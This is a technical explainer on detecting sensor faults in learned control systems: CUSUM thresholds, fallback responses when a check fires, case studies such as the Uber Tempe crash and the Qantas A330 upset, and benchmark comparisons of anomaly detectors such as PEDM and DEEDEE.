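A slower drift can be more dangerous. At 0.07 m per step, g grows by 0.02 m per step and takes 50 steps to reach the threshold. If this drift begins at 50 m, the cart brakes after 41 steps, 9 m from the obstacle, and hits it at 3.2 m/s without an alarm. With a threshold of 0.8 m, the alarm would sound after 40 steps, just in time for the cart to stop if it braked at once. A drift of 0.05 m per step or less never raises g above zero.

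CUSUM immediately catches a +4 m bias that appears mid-run, because the first residual raises g to 3.95 m. Like the rate rule, it misses a bias that was there from start-up. It can also raise a false alarm when the sensor is working. If a worn wheel makes the cart overestimate its speed by 10%, the prediction falls by 1.1 m per step while the reading correctly falls by 1 m. The residuals are again 0.1 m, and the alarm comes after 20 steps.

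### Choosing the slack and threshold

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, choose the slack first, because if it is too small, g keeps growing in normal operation and eventually passes any threshold. They use squared residuals, scaled so that each sensor contributes 1 per step on average when nothing is wrong, so the slack must be larger than the number of sensors. They then choose the threshold to get the desired average number of steps between false alarms.

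For ordinary residuals, measured in standard deviations, Bourazas gives an approximation by David Siegmund:

steps between false alarms ≈ [exp(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1] / (2k²)

With k = 0.5 and ten steps a second, a threshold of about 8.6 gives one false alarm an hour, and a threshold of about 15.5 gives one per 1,000 hours. Raising the threshold from 8.6 to 15.5 increases the average delay in catching a shift of one standard deviation from about 18 steps to 31. The delay less than doubles while false alarms become a thousand times rarer, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold and the delay grows only linearly. But the cart travels 13 m during the 13 extra steps.

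The formula assumes independent residuals. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM designed to raise a false alarm every 200 readings raises one every 38 if neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5, and every 743 if the correlation is −0.5. The cart's one-step residuals tend to be negatively correlated, because an error that raises one residual lowers the next and mostly cancels out in the sum. Long spells of sunlight push the correlation in the positive direction. The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each value from earlier ones and apply CUSUM to its prediction errors.

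*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, compares CUSUM with a limit of three standard deviations on single readings. The CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 and checks for shifts in both directions.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Average readings to alarm, single-reading limit | Average readings to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
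| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.7 |

CUSUM is much faster at catching small shifts and slightly slower at catching large ones, so engineers often run both. They can also start g at half the threshold after a repair, in case the repair didn't work. This cuts the average delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430. These figures are for independent readings and a constant shift. On the more varied faults that Mittag and colleagues simulated, CUSUM's average score was no better than chance.

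### Testing a threshold

A threshold performs better on the recordings used to choose it than on new ones, so the engineer needs to test it on separate normal runs. Axelsson raised a similar objection to an evaluation that reported low false alarm rates for intrusion detectors, because the developers had already seen very similar data. The test also has to be long enough, because a check that raises no alarms in T hours could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 3/T per hour, at 95% confidence. Showing that the cart has less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours would therefore take about 3,000 hours without an alarm.

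A low overall false alarm rate can hide a high rate in one operating condition. Suppose the cart spends 10% of its time in bright sunlight, where the check raises false alarms on 1% of steps, and the check never raises one elsewhere. The overall rate is 0.1%, but the check raises 360 false alarms per hour of sunlight. Different stages of a run need separate tests too. In the normal lunar lander runs that Mittag and colleagues recorded, six of the eight detectors tended to give higher scores late in the run.

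The engineer should count alarms per hour as well as per step. If a new sensor reports twenty times a second instead of ten, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step produces 72 false alarms an hour instead of 36. Per-step figures can also exaggerate the number of interruptions, since one burst of sunlight may cause violations at ten successive steps but stop the cart only once.

Normal runs cannot show how many faults a check misses. To measure that, the engineer has to add faults of different sizes to the readings and record how far the cart travels before each alarm. This test still covers only the faults that somebody thought to add, and an attacker who knows the threshold can keep the error just below it.

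All these tests need repeating when the policy changes, because a new policy takes the machine into different states. If a retrained cart drives at 14 m/s, its reading falls by 1.4 m per step, and the simple rate rule, which allows at most 1.3 m, rejects every correct reading at full speed. A rule that uses the cart's speed would avoid this problem, but the sensor may be noisier at 14 m/s. The conformal guarantee also no longer holds, because the new runs are not exchangeable with the old ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that scores on successful robot runs stayed similar when the task changed, so an old threshold may still work, but only new recordings can confirm it.

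## What the system should do when a check fires

An alarm makes the cart safer only if it changes what the cart does next. The system can drop the rejected reading, hold the last accepted one, substitute a prediction, switch to another sensor, hand over to a simpler controller, stop, or call a person. Each fallback relies on something else working, and the wrong one can do more damage than the fault.

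### Dropping, holding or predicting a reading

Suppose the cart's check compares each reading with the last accepted one, minus the distance travelled since. Three situations test the fallbacks:

- Short fault: the sensor reads 50 m for five steps, while the true distance falls from 14 m to 10 m.
- Lasting bias: a +4 m bias appears when the cart is 19 m from the obstacle, and it stays.
- Person in the way: the sensor works, but someone steps out 11 m ahead and stands still while the obstacle is 30 m away. The check rejects these correct readings because they are far below the predicted ones.

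| Response | Short fault | Lasting bias | Person in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | hits at 3.2 m/s | hits at 4.5 m/s | stops 1 m short |
| Hold the last accepted reading | hits at 3.2 m/s | hits at 10 m/s | hits at 10 m/s |
| Subtract the distance travelled | stops 2 m short | stops 2 m short | hits at 10 m/s |
| Switch to a second, working sensor | stops 2 m short | stops 2 m short | stops 1 m short |
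| Stop at the first alarm | stops 4 m short | stops 9 m short | stops 1 m short |

Holding the last reading for five steps overstates the distance by 5 m. At a true distance of 10 m, the policy still receives 15 m and holds its speed. Subtracting 1 m from the held reading at each step gives the correct 10 m. If the bias lasts, holding is worse than having no check, because the check rejects every biased reading and the policy receives 20 m until the cart hits the obstacle at full speed. Without the check, the biased readings would at least have triggered the brakes at 8 m.

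Holding assumes that the quantity hardly changes during the gap. That is reasonable for the temperature of a large water tank over a few minutes, but the cart's 2 m margin covers only two held readings. The software therefore needs a time limit on holding and another fallback for when it expires.

If the software drops a reading, it must either skip the decision or fill in another number, because the policy's network needs a number for every input. If it skips the decision and repeats the last action, this cart behaves exactly as if the software had held the last reading, because the policy has no memory. If it fills in a zero, the cart brakes. Dropping readings works well only if the policy was trained with missing inputs, or if a filter in front of it fills the gap with its own prediction. Engineers face a similar choice when a wireless link loses a command to a motor. *Formation Control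 in Multi-Agent Systems Over Packet Dropping Links* (2015) notes that neither sending zero nor repeating the last command is better in general, so they have to choose by simulation or experiment.

Predicting missing readings is worth the effort mainly when gaps are frequent. In *Cyber-Physical Control over Wireless Sensor and Actuator Networks with Packet Loss* (2010), the accumulated control error rose from 7.1 with no losses to 32.9 when the network lost 20% of its packets, and three compensation methods made little difference at that loss rate. At 40% losses, the error was 169.6 without compensation and 100.6 with one of the methods.

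Prediction depends on an accurate model of the machine. If the cart's speed estimate is 10% too low, its distance estimate drifts by 0.1 m per step and uses up the safety margin in 20 steps. Unstable machines can run on predictions for less time. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations* (2019) compared several ways of filling in missing readings for trained agents. When many readings were missing, none worked well on a simulated double pendulum, which the agent has to balance upright.

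Replacing a rejected reading with the model's prediction has a more basic limit, as the case of the person in the way shows. The prediction uses only information already available to the model, so if the check rejects a correct but unexpected reading, the replacement discards the evidence that the person is there. The cart could reduce this risk by using the shorter of the rejected reading and the prediction. It would then stop for the person and also handle the +4 m bias, but a false reading of 3 m would make it brake unnecessarily.

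### Rejecting surprising input

The cart's prediction takes one subtraction, but nobody can write a rule that simple for a camera image. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use a world model instead, a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. Their agent is based on DreamerV3, an existing system that trains a policy inside such a model. At each step the model forms two probability distributions over z, its compact description of the current situation. One uses only the history h, and the other also uses the new observation x. Surprise is the divergence between them:

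surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the observation leaves the prediction unchanged and grows as the two distributions become more different. In the driving and navigation simulators tested, stronger noise produced more surprise.

An agent with several sensors can ignore the ones that cause the most surprise. Testing every combination of seven sensors would take 2⁷ = 128 evaluations, but the researchers' algorithm takes 14. It measures the surprise from each sensor alone, then blanks out the sensors one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and measures again after each. The agent acts on whichever set gave the least surprise. Blanking a sensor would itself raise the surprise if the network had never been trained on blank sensors, so the researchers blanked sensors at random during training.

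They tested this agent on three tasks in the driving simulator CARLA, with up to five failed sensors, and on three navigation tasks with three overlapping camera views. It was consistently the most robust of the agents they compared. When the fault was Gaussian noise (random speckle), it roughly matched an agent trained on that noise. Delayed images were harder for every agent. At least one sensor always worked, so these tests don't show what happens when all the sensors fail together.

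An agent with a single camera has no other sensor to fall back on, so it must act on either the image or its own prediction. The world model reconstructs the image, and the agent accepts the image if the reconstruction error is below a threshold, set five standard deviations from the average error in normal driving. If the image fails, the agent removes some noise and tests it again. If it still fails, the agent rejects it and acts on the predicted state. Predictions drift, so the agent realigns its internal state when it next accepts an image. On a four-lane driving task, this method scored highest for every type of noise tested. Corrupting a larger share of the images generally did more harm than making the noise stronger.

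The 2025 preprint of *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* also reports results for other rejection rules on that task. One used a classifier trained on 200,000 images, with and without Gaussian noise, and another used the surprise measure. The table shows average scores with 75% of the images corrupted.

| Corruption | Trained classifier | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 571.9 | 241.7 |
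| Blocked regions | 483.5 | 275.6 |
| Colour fringes | −188.4 | 105.5 |
| Changing brightness or contrast | −466.1 | 71.7 |
| Glare | −578.1 | 100.4 |

The classifier was better on the noise it had trained on and on blocked regions, but its scores were negative for the other three types of corruption. Surprise did moderately well on all five, but the reported spread of its scores was larger than the average for each.

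Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested rejection on Cosmos, a video-generation model, using a clip of a robot arm pouring a drink with 75% of the frames corrupted. Rejection raised the average quality score of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810. The score measures how good the video looks and how consistent it is, and no robot acted on the video.

Both versions of the method favour input that fits the model's expectations. A pedestrian who suddenly appears is also surprising, so the agent may blank out the only camera with a view of the pedestrian. A frozen image of an empty road may cause hardly any surprise while the car is waiting at a junction.

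### Switching to another sensor

A second sensor can replace a guess with a real measurement if it doesn't share the fault and the software can identify which sensor to trust. When the cart's two sensors disagree, the software can use the shorter distance without deciding which sensor is right. A falsely long reading then does no harm, but a falsely short one can stop the cart early.

Airliners carry three of the relevant units, but this did not prevent an accident on a Qantas flight in October 2008. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how the Airbus A330's computers handled angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. They normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2. If either value differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a memorised value for 1.2 seconds. On this flight, unit 1 produced repeated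 false spikes. The logic could not handle spikes separated by the same 1.2 seconds, and the computers pitched the aircraft's nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

The two other units worked normally throughout. The weak point was the temporary fallback, which the designers had not tested against a fault that returned just as the fallback ended. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus redesigned the logic afterward. Tests of the cart's hold rule should therefore include faults that return after exactly as many steps as the rule holds a reading.

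### Handing over to a simpler controller

If the policy can't be trusted with the current observation, a simpler program can take over. This assumes the simpler program is safe in the current situation and doesn't depend on the same bad reading. For example, a cart controller that brakes whenever the measured distance is under 15 m won't brake if the sensor is stuck at 30 m.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a deployed system with such a fallback. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane used an agent to run the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Trane's existing rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for comparison.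 Over three months at each site, the agent used less energy than that controller, by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. It could guarantee that it met the action constraints because it generated up to 100,000 candidate actions and considered only those within the limits. If a chiller's temperature setting must not exceed 42°F, the agent never sends a higher one, whatever the sensor readings are.

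A limit on a future reading, such as keeping the supply water at or below 45°F, also depends on the weather, the load on the building and the equipment. The agent could only predict whether an action would respect it. Ten neural networks made the prediction, and the agent discarded an action if

average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions > limit

If the networks predict 44.6°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.6°F, the sum is 45.2°F and the agent discards the action, even though the average is within the limit. Adding the standard deviation accounts for disagreement between the networks but not for an error they all share, such as one caused by a wrong input. During the trials, the agent kept readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some limits were too strict for either to meet.

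Bad sensor data was a constant problem. The team found missing values, physically implausible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and mismatched units. They repaired some of the historical data and left the rest out of training. Similar faults occurred in live operation, and automatic checks caught many of them. If a measurement was missing from the current five-minute window and the gap was small, the software used an earlier value from a limited look-back period. Holding an earlier value fails on the cart, but water temperatures change far more slowly than the cart's distance. People found other faults only by watching the system closely, or after it had lost control of the plant.

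Sensor drift sometimes made a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave exactly 45°F on the main thermometer. This saved energy but relied on the error staying the same. If a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer overnight, the same setting would put the supply 2°F over the limit until the agent adapted. If the main thermometer was the faulty one, the water was already too warm.

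The rule-based controller ran the plant by default until an operator flipped a switch to hand control to the agent. The rule-based controller took over again automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Staff at either company could also switch the agent off if its recommendations worried them. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before the agent could resume. This requirement keeps the plant from alternating between controllers whenever a doubtful reading comes and goes. The arrangement works because the rule-based controller already ran the building adequately and a cooling plant allows time for a person to investigate. The automatic trigger still depends on the sensors, so a thermometer that reads too low could hide a violation.

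A fallback can also take over so often that the policy hardly matters. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) tested a policy for running an electricity network that hands uncertain cases to a conventional optimiser. At one setting, the fallback closed 88.0% of the gap in constraint costs but was in use 61.5% of the time. If the optimiser is that reliable and fast enough, the engineer might reasonably use it all the time.

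### Stopping

Stopping does best in the cart's table because this cart can stop safely anywhere. Even so, a check with 36 false alarms an hour would make it useless for deliveries. A drone that cuts its motors in mid-air will fall, and a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind.

A robotaxi company may therefore prefer its cars to pull over, but that requires correct observations too. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, braked but still hit a pedestrian. It then pulled to the right to get out of traffic and dragged the person about 20 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times in *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). The car should have stayed still, but its software had misclassified the collision as one from the side, for which it was designed to pull over, as Transport Topics reported in *Cruise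 Recalls Cars After Pedestrian Was Dragged*. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

### Calling a person

A person can recognise situations that no rule covers, but only if they have enough time and information and aren't already busy. At full speed, the cart covers its 2 m margin in 0.2 s, faster than anyone can react, so it would have to start braking before asking for help.

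Many machines may also ask for help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat these as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion in some cases. Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute and the cars send 30. After ten minutes, 200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 20 minutes to reach the front. Staffing for the average number of requests fails here because one cause affects every car. A comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff released them mattered. Waymo responded by giving its cars information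 about outages so that they could make more decisions themselves.

A person may also misunderstand the alarm. In another case the ATSB investigated, engine alerts pushed a warning about disagreeing air data off the cockpit screen. By the time the crew dealt with it, the airspeeds matched again, so the crew concluded that the angle-of-attack sensors were at fault. The procedure for that fault included a caution about false stall warnings. When a real one came during the approach, the crew disregarded it.

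### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) documents in detail how perception errors and a deliberately delayed response combined. The report concerns object labels, path prediction and hand-designed braking rules, so it is not evidence about how a learned driving policy behaves.

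The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
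| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Every time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, even though they showed someone moving steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A flicker check would probably have flagged the changing labels, but it would have helped only if the software had then ignored the label and kept using the positions, which were reliable.

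The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then held back from braking for one second. Uber called this delay action suppression. It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had introduced it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

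After the second had passed, the software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 m away and moving at 19.3 m/s. By a rough calculation, braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 8 m/s (18 mph) and might have given the pedestrian time to get clear. But with the increase in deceleration limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so even without the suppression the car would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. The suppression mattered less than the 4.4 seconds the system took to recognise the danger after detecting her.

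Uber relied on the operator as its main safeguard in an emergency. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked back at the road about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfectly working sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

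The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It also found that Uber contributed by not adequately assessing safety risks, not overseeing operators effectively, and not having measures against the complacency that comes with supervising automation. It traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

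After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. It also removed action suppression, raised the limit on how quickly braking can increase, to 20 m/s³, and allowed hard braking even when it can only make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the suppression, but by then it had lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

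## How learned detectors compare with simple statistics

The cart's checks work because an engineer knows how fast the cart moves and how hard it brakes. For a walking robot or a lander with three engines, engineers may be unable to write down equivalent limits. They can instead fit a learned detector to recordings of normal operation. The detector then scores how unusual each new observation or sequence of observations is.

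Studies usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector that computes two simple statistics can match the AUROC of some much more complicated ones, but the result depends heavily on which faults the researchers tested and how they ran the comparison.

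### How the detectors compute a score

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation x lies from the average of the normal data, allowing for how much each quantity usually varies and how the quantities vary together. Its square is

M = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the normal data and Σ is its covariance matrix. Suppose the cart estimates its speed twice, from its wheels and from its distance sensor, and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9 in normal runs. If both are one standard deviation above average, M is about 1. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, M is 20, although a range check would pass both values. With normally distributed data, only one pair in 1,000 exceeds 13.8.

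A statistical detector's accuracy depends on which numbers it uses. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the numbers that an Atari-playing policy network computes just before it chooses an action. They fitted a separate mean and covariance for each action and scored each frame by its distance from the nearest mean. Half of the test frames were abnormal, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. With mild noise on the game Breakout, the detector was 63.3% accurate. Estimating the mean and covariance from only the most tightly clustered part of the data raised this to 88.5%. But on the game Asterix, neither version could recognise frames from a different game, Space Invaders. A policy network may discard information that isn't needed to choose an action, and a detector that relies on these numbers can't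 recover it.

The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, is a learned version of the cart rule that predicts the next reading from the last action. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) trained five neural networks, each on a different random sample of the normal data. Given the current state and action, each network predicts a mean and a variance for every quantity in the next state. PEDM draws 200 predictions from each network, 1,000 in all, and scores the step by the smallest squared error among them, so one good prediction is enough to make a step look normal. Haider and colleagues also tried scoring the spread of the predictions, but on a pole-balancing task this gave an AUROC of only 0.49, compared with 0.96 for the smallest error. They suspect that the networks often made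 the same confident mistake.

PEDM did well on large changes to masses, forces and actions, with average scores between 0.85 and 0.96 on four tasks. It scored only 0.57 on sensor drift in a pole-balancing task. The cart's one-step residual is also poor at detecting sensor drift.

DEXTER, Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, scores a window of the last ten observations. For each observed quantity, it uses a software library to compute 794 statistics of the ten values, such as their median, the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbours. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. It consists of many decision trees that split the normal data at random points until each item is isolated. An unusual item usually needs fewer splits, so a shorter path through the trees gives a higher score. DEXTER then averages the scores over all the observed quantities.

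DEEDEE, which Aljaafari and colleagues based on DEXTER, keeps the windows and the isolation forests but replaces the 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the window. The other is the similarity between the latest value and the earlier ones:

k = s × exp(−d/σ²)

Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each of the nine before it, and s and σ are constants. Aljaafari and colleagues set s to 1.5 and tuned σ on 100 separate episodes.

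At full speed, the cart's latest reading differs from the nine before it by 1 m, 2 m and so on up to 9 m, so d is 285. If σ² is also 285, k is about 0.55. A sensor frozen at 30 m makes d zero and k 1.5. Normal runs produce that k only after the cart has stopped near the obstacle, so the isolation forest can flag a k of 1.5 combined with a mean of 30 m. A constant +4 m bias is harder to catch because it changes k for only a few steps after it appears. Then d returns to 285 and the mean is 4 m higher, as it would be for a normal cart 4 m further back.

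### The lunar lander benchmark

Mittag and colleagues published OOD-RL-Bench, a lunar lander benchmark, in July 2026. The agent observes eight numbers that describe the lander's position, velocity, tilt, rotation and leg contacts. The researchers fitted all eight detectors to the same 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, and in the test runs the fault began a third of the way through.

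| Detector | What it scores | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | error in predicting the next state | 0.874 |
| Time-series features | statistics of a window of observations | 0.839 |
| Kernel density | rarity of similar cases in the normal data | 0.730 |
| Ensemble disagreement | spread of several networks' predictions | 0.720 |
| Autoencoder | error in compressing and rebuilding the input | 0.705 |
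| Mahalanobis distance | distance from the normal mean | 0.649 |
| Lyapunov divergence | how fast similar trajectories separate | 0.539 |
| CUSUM | accumulated deviation from a normal value | 0.495 |

The time-series detector works on the same principle as DEXTER but is a separate implementation. The averages hide large differences between faults.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the observations | time-series features | 0.999 |
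| Dropout (values set to zero) | time-series features | 0.998 |
| Broken correlations | time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift in all observations | kernel density | 0.997 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Stuck engine command | kernel density | 0.919 |
| Scaled movement | PEDM | 0.927 |
| Gradually increasing scaling | PEDM | 0.869 |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 |

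The near-perfect scores are for faults that make the readings jump. For example, Mittag and colleagues shuffled some of the quantities in time to break the correlations, so the lander's reported height could rise and fall wildly from one step to the next. A rate-of-change rule would probably catch much of this too.

Delayed observations contain no unusual values and still change smoothly. PEDM has some chance of detecting the delay because the lander appears to respond late to its engines. The time-series detector, which did very well on noise, scored 0.533 on delays, barely better than guessing. If the readings include the true time they were taken, the one-line freshness check would do better than all eight detectors, none of which used such times.

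Even a detector with a high AUROC can raise far too many false alarms. PEDM would have to raise an alarm on 38% of normal steps to catch 95% of abnormal ones, averaged over the nine faults. That rate would produce about 13,600 false alarms an hour on the cart. With its own, much stricter threshold, PEDM took an average of 297 steps to raise an alarm when the lander's movement was scaled. The time-series detector took an average of 27 steps, although its AUROC was slightly lower (0.899 against 0.927).

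### Comparing the same time steps

A common way to test a detector is to start a fault partway through a run, label the earlier steps normal and the later ones abnormal, and compare the detector's scores on the two groups. This confounds the effect of the fault with the effect of time. A detector that ignored the observations and output only the step number would get a perfect AUROC on any run tested this way.

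Mittag and colleagues labelled normal runs as if a fault had begun at the usual step. Lyapunov divergence scored 0.812 on these runs, although there was nothing to detect. The researchers therefore compared each score after the start of a fault with the score at the same step of a normal run that used the same random seed. Lyapunov divergence fell from 0.901 on the before-and-after comparison to 0.539 on the matched comparison, and PEDM fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

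The bias can also go the other way. In two of Haider and colleagues' tasks, the robot moves quickly into a stable position and stays there, so the unusual part of a normal run is its beginning. Detectors that flag rare observations gave those early, normal steps the highest scores, and some got AUROCs as low as 0.23. The bias doesn't always rise or fall steadily, either. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) used the uncertainty of the agent's networks as a score, which passed the alarm threshold mainly in the middle of a normal run of a pendulum task.

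The studies of PEDM, DEXTER and DEEDEE all used before-and-after labels and started the fault at a random step. The random start weakens the bias but doesn't remove it, because late steps are still more likely to be abnormal than early ones. Some of DEXTER's results look suspicious for this reason. On a pole-balancing task, it scored between 0.72 and 0.76 on five kinds of minor disturbance, most of them changes of about 1% that hardly affect the agent, but only 0.55 to 0.71 on severe versions of the same disturbances. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this pattern to the long window that DEXTER needs, but the detector may be responding partly to the time within the run. Only a matched comparison could rule out that explanation.

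Matching a faulty run with a normal run that has the same seed doesn't isolate the fault if the fault changes the lander's path. The lander is soon in a different place in each run, so a detector can score well by recognising the fault's later effects, such as the lander being off course.

### Faults added to a recording

Mittag and colleagues applied four of the nine faults, the stuck engine command and the three kinds of scaling, while the lander was flying. They added the other five, including noise, dropout and delay, to recordings of normal runs, so the agent never acted on the observations those faults corrupted.

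If an engineer adds 4 m to every reading in a normal recording of the cart, the cart appears to brake at 16 m and stop with 6 m to spare. With a real +4 m bias, the cart brakes at a reading of 12 m, as it always does, and hits the obstacle. A detector that has learned that this cart brakes at a reading of 12 m would catch the fault in the edited recording but miss the real one.

Real faults can also be easier to catch than edited ones, because an agent that acts on wrong observations may end up in states it never normally visits. The stuck engine command made the lander drift into unusual states, so kernel density scored 0.919 even though it does not model the engines. For the cart, a detector that relied on such effects could be too late, because a cart much closer to the obstacle than usual may have no room to stop.

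Adding faults after a run has been recorded means every detector is tested on the same corrupted run. This is a reasonable way to test whether a detector can recognise noise, but it can't measure how long a machine has between the start of a fault and a crash.

### Two statistics against 794

Nasvytis and colleagues designed a test in which the agent does act on the corrupted observations. Noise is present throughout the run, and the agent has trained with it. The noise is independent from one reading to the next until a random step, when it becomes correlated with its own past but stays the same size, similar to the effect of a smudge on a lens.

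Aljaafari and colleagues used this test and two others to compare DEEDEE with DEXTER and PEDM. The table shows their published AUROCs for each type of fault, averaged over two tasks.

| Type of fault | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise on the observations | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Correlated disturbances of the true state | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Changed actions, masses or forces | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

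The abstract of the DEEDEE paper reports a gain of about 5 percentage points over strong baselines, with roughly 1/600 of the compute. The 5 points are DEEDEE's lead over DEXTER in the first row. In the last row DEEDEE is slightly behind, but the table may overstate this gap, because two of the DEXTER scores are much higher than the ones Nasvytis and colleagues reported for the same tests. The compute figure comes from training times of about 2 seconds for DEEDEE and 20 minutes for DEXTER. PEDM took 4 minutes, about 110 times as long as DEEDEE.

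Surprisingly, a mean and a similarity can detect a change in correlation. Aljaafari and colleagues leave the reason as an open question, but some arithmetic suggests that correlated errors affect both statistics. The mean of ten independent errors has about 0.32 times the spread of a single error. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.9 that fades gradually over longer gaps, the errors cancel less and the ratio rises to 0.85. The latest value also becomes more like the ones before it, so the noise contributes less than half as much to d.

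The same change makes the cart's one-step residual smaller, because the residual contains the difference between two successive errors, and at a correlation of 0.9 that difference is about a third of its usual size. A detector that flags only large prediction errors would give the faulty sensor an unusually good score. This helps explain why PEDM did badly on most of these tests.

DEEDEE needs both of its statistics. On the correlated observation noise, it averaged 0.86 with both, compared with 0.78 for the mean alone and 0.82 for the similarity alone. On changed actions, masses and forces in a robot-arm task, the similarity alone scored between 0.50 and 0.55, close to guessing.

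### Why simple methods rank differently

Mahalanobis distance and CUSUM did badly on the lunar lander, while DEEDEE beat far more elaborate detectors on its own tests. These results are compatible because these simple methods work very differently. Mahalanobis distance treats normal operation as a cloud of points around one mean, which is a poor description of a lander that descends, slows and touches down. DEEDEE uses recent history, and its isolation forests can fit a normal range of almost any shape. The lander benchmark didn't include DEEDEE, but the detector there that used windowed statistics came second.

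CUSUM scored low mostly because of what it added up. The cart's CUSUM adds up residuals to catch slow sensor drift, and none of the nine lander faults is a slow sensor drift. The fault that Mittag and colleagues call "gradual drift" changes how far the lander moves at each step. Nasvytis and colleagues instead used CUSUM to add up DEXTER's scores. On the pole-balancing task, with medium noise and one-step correlation, this raised an alarm after about 13 steps on average, compared with 133 when CUSUM added up PEDM's scores.

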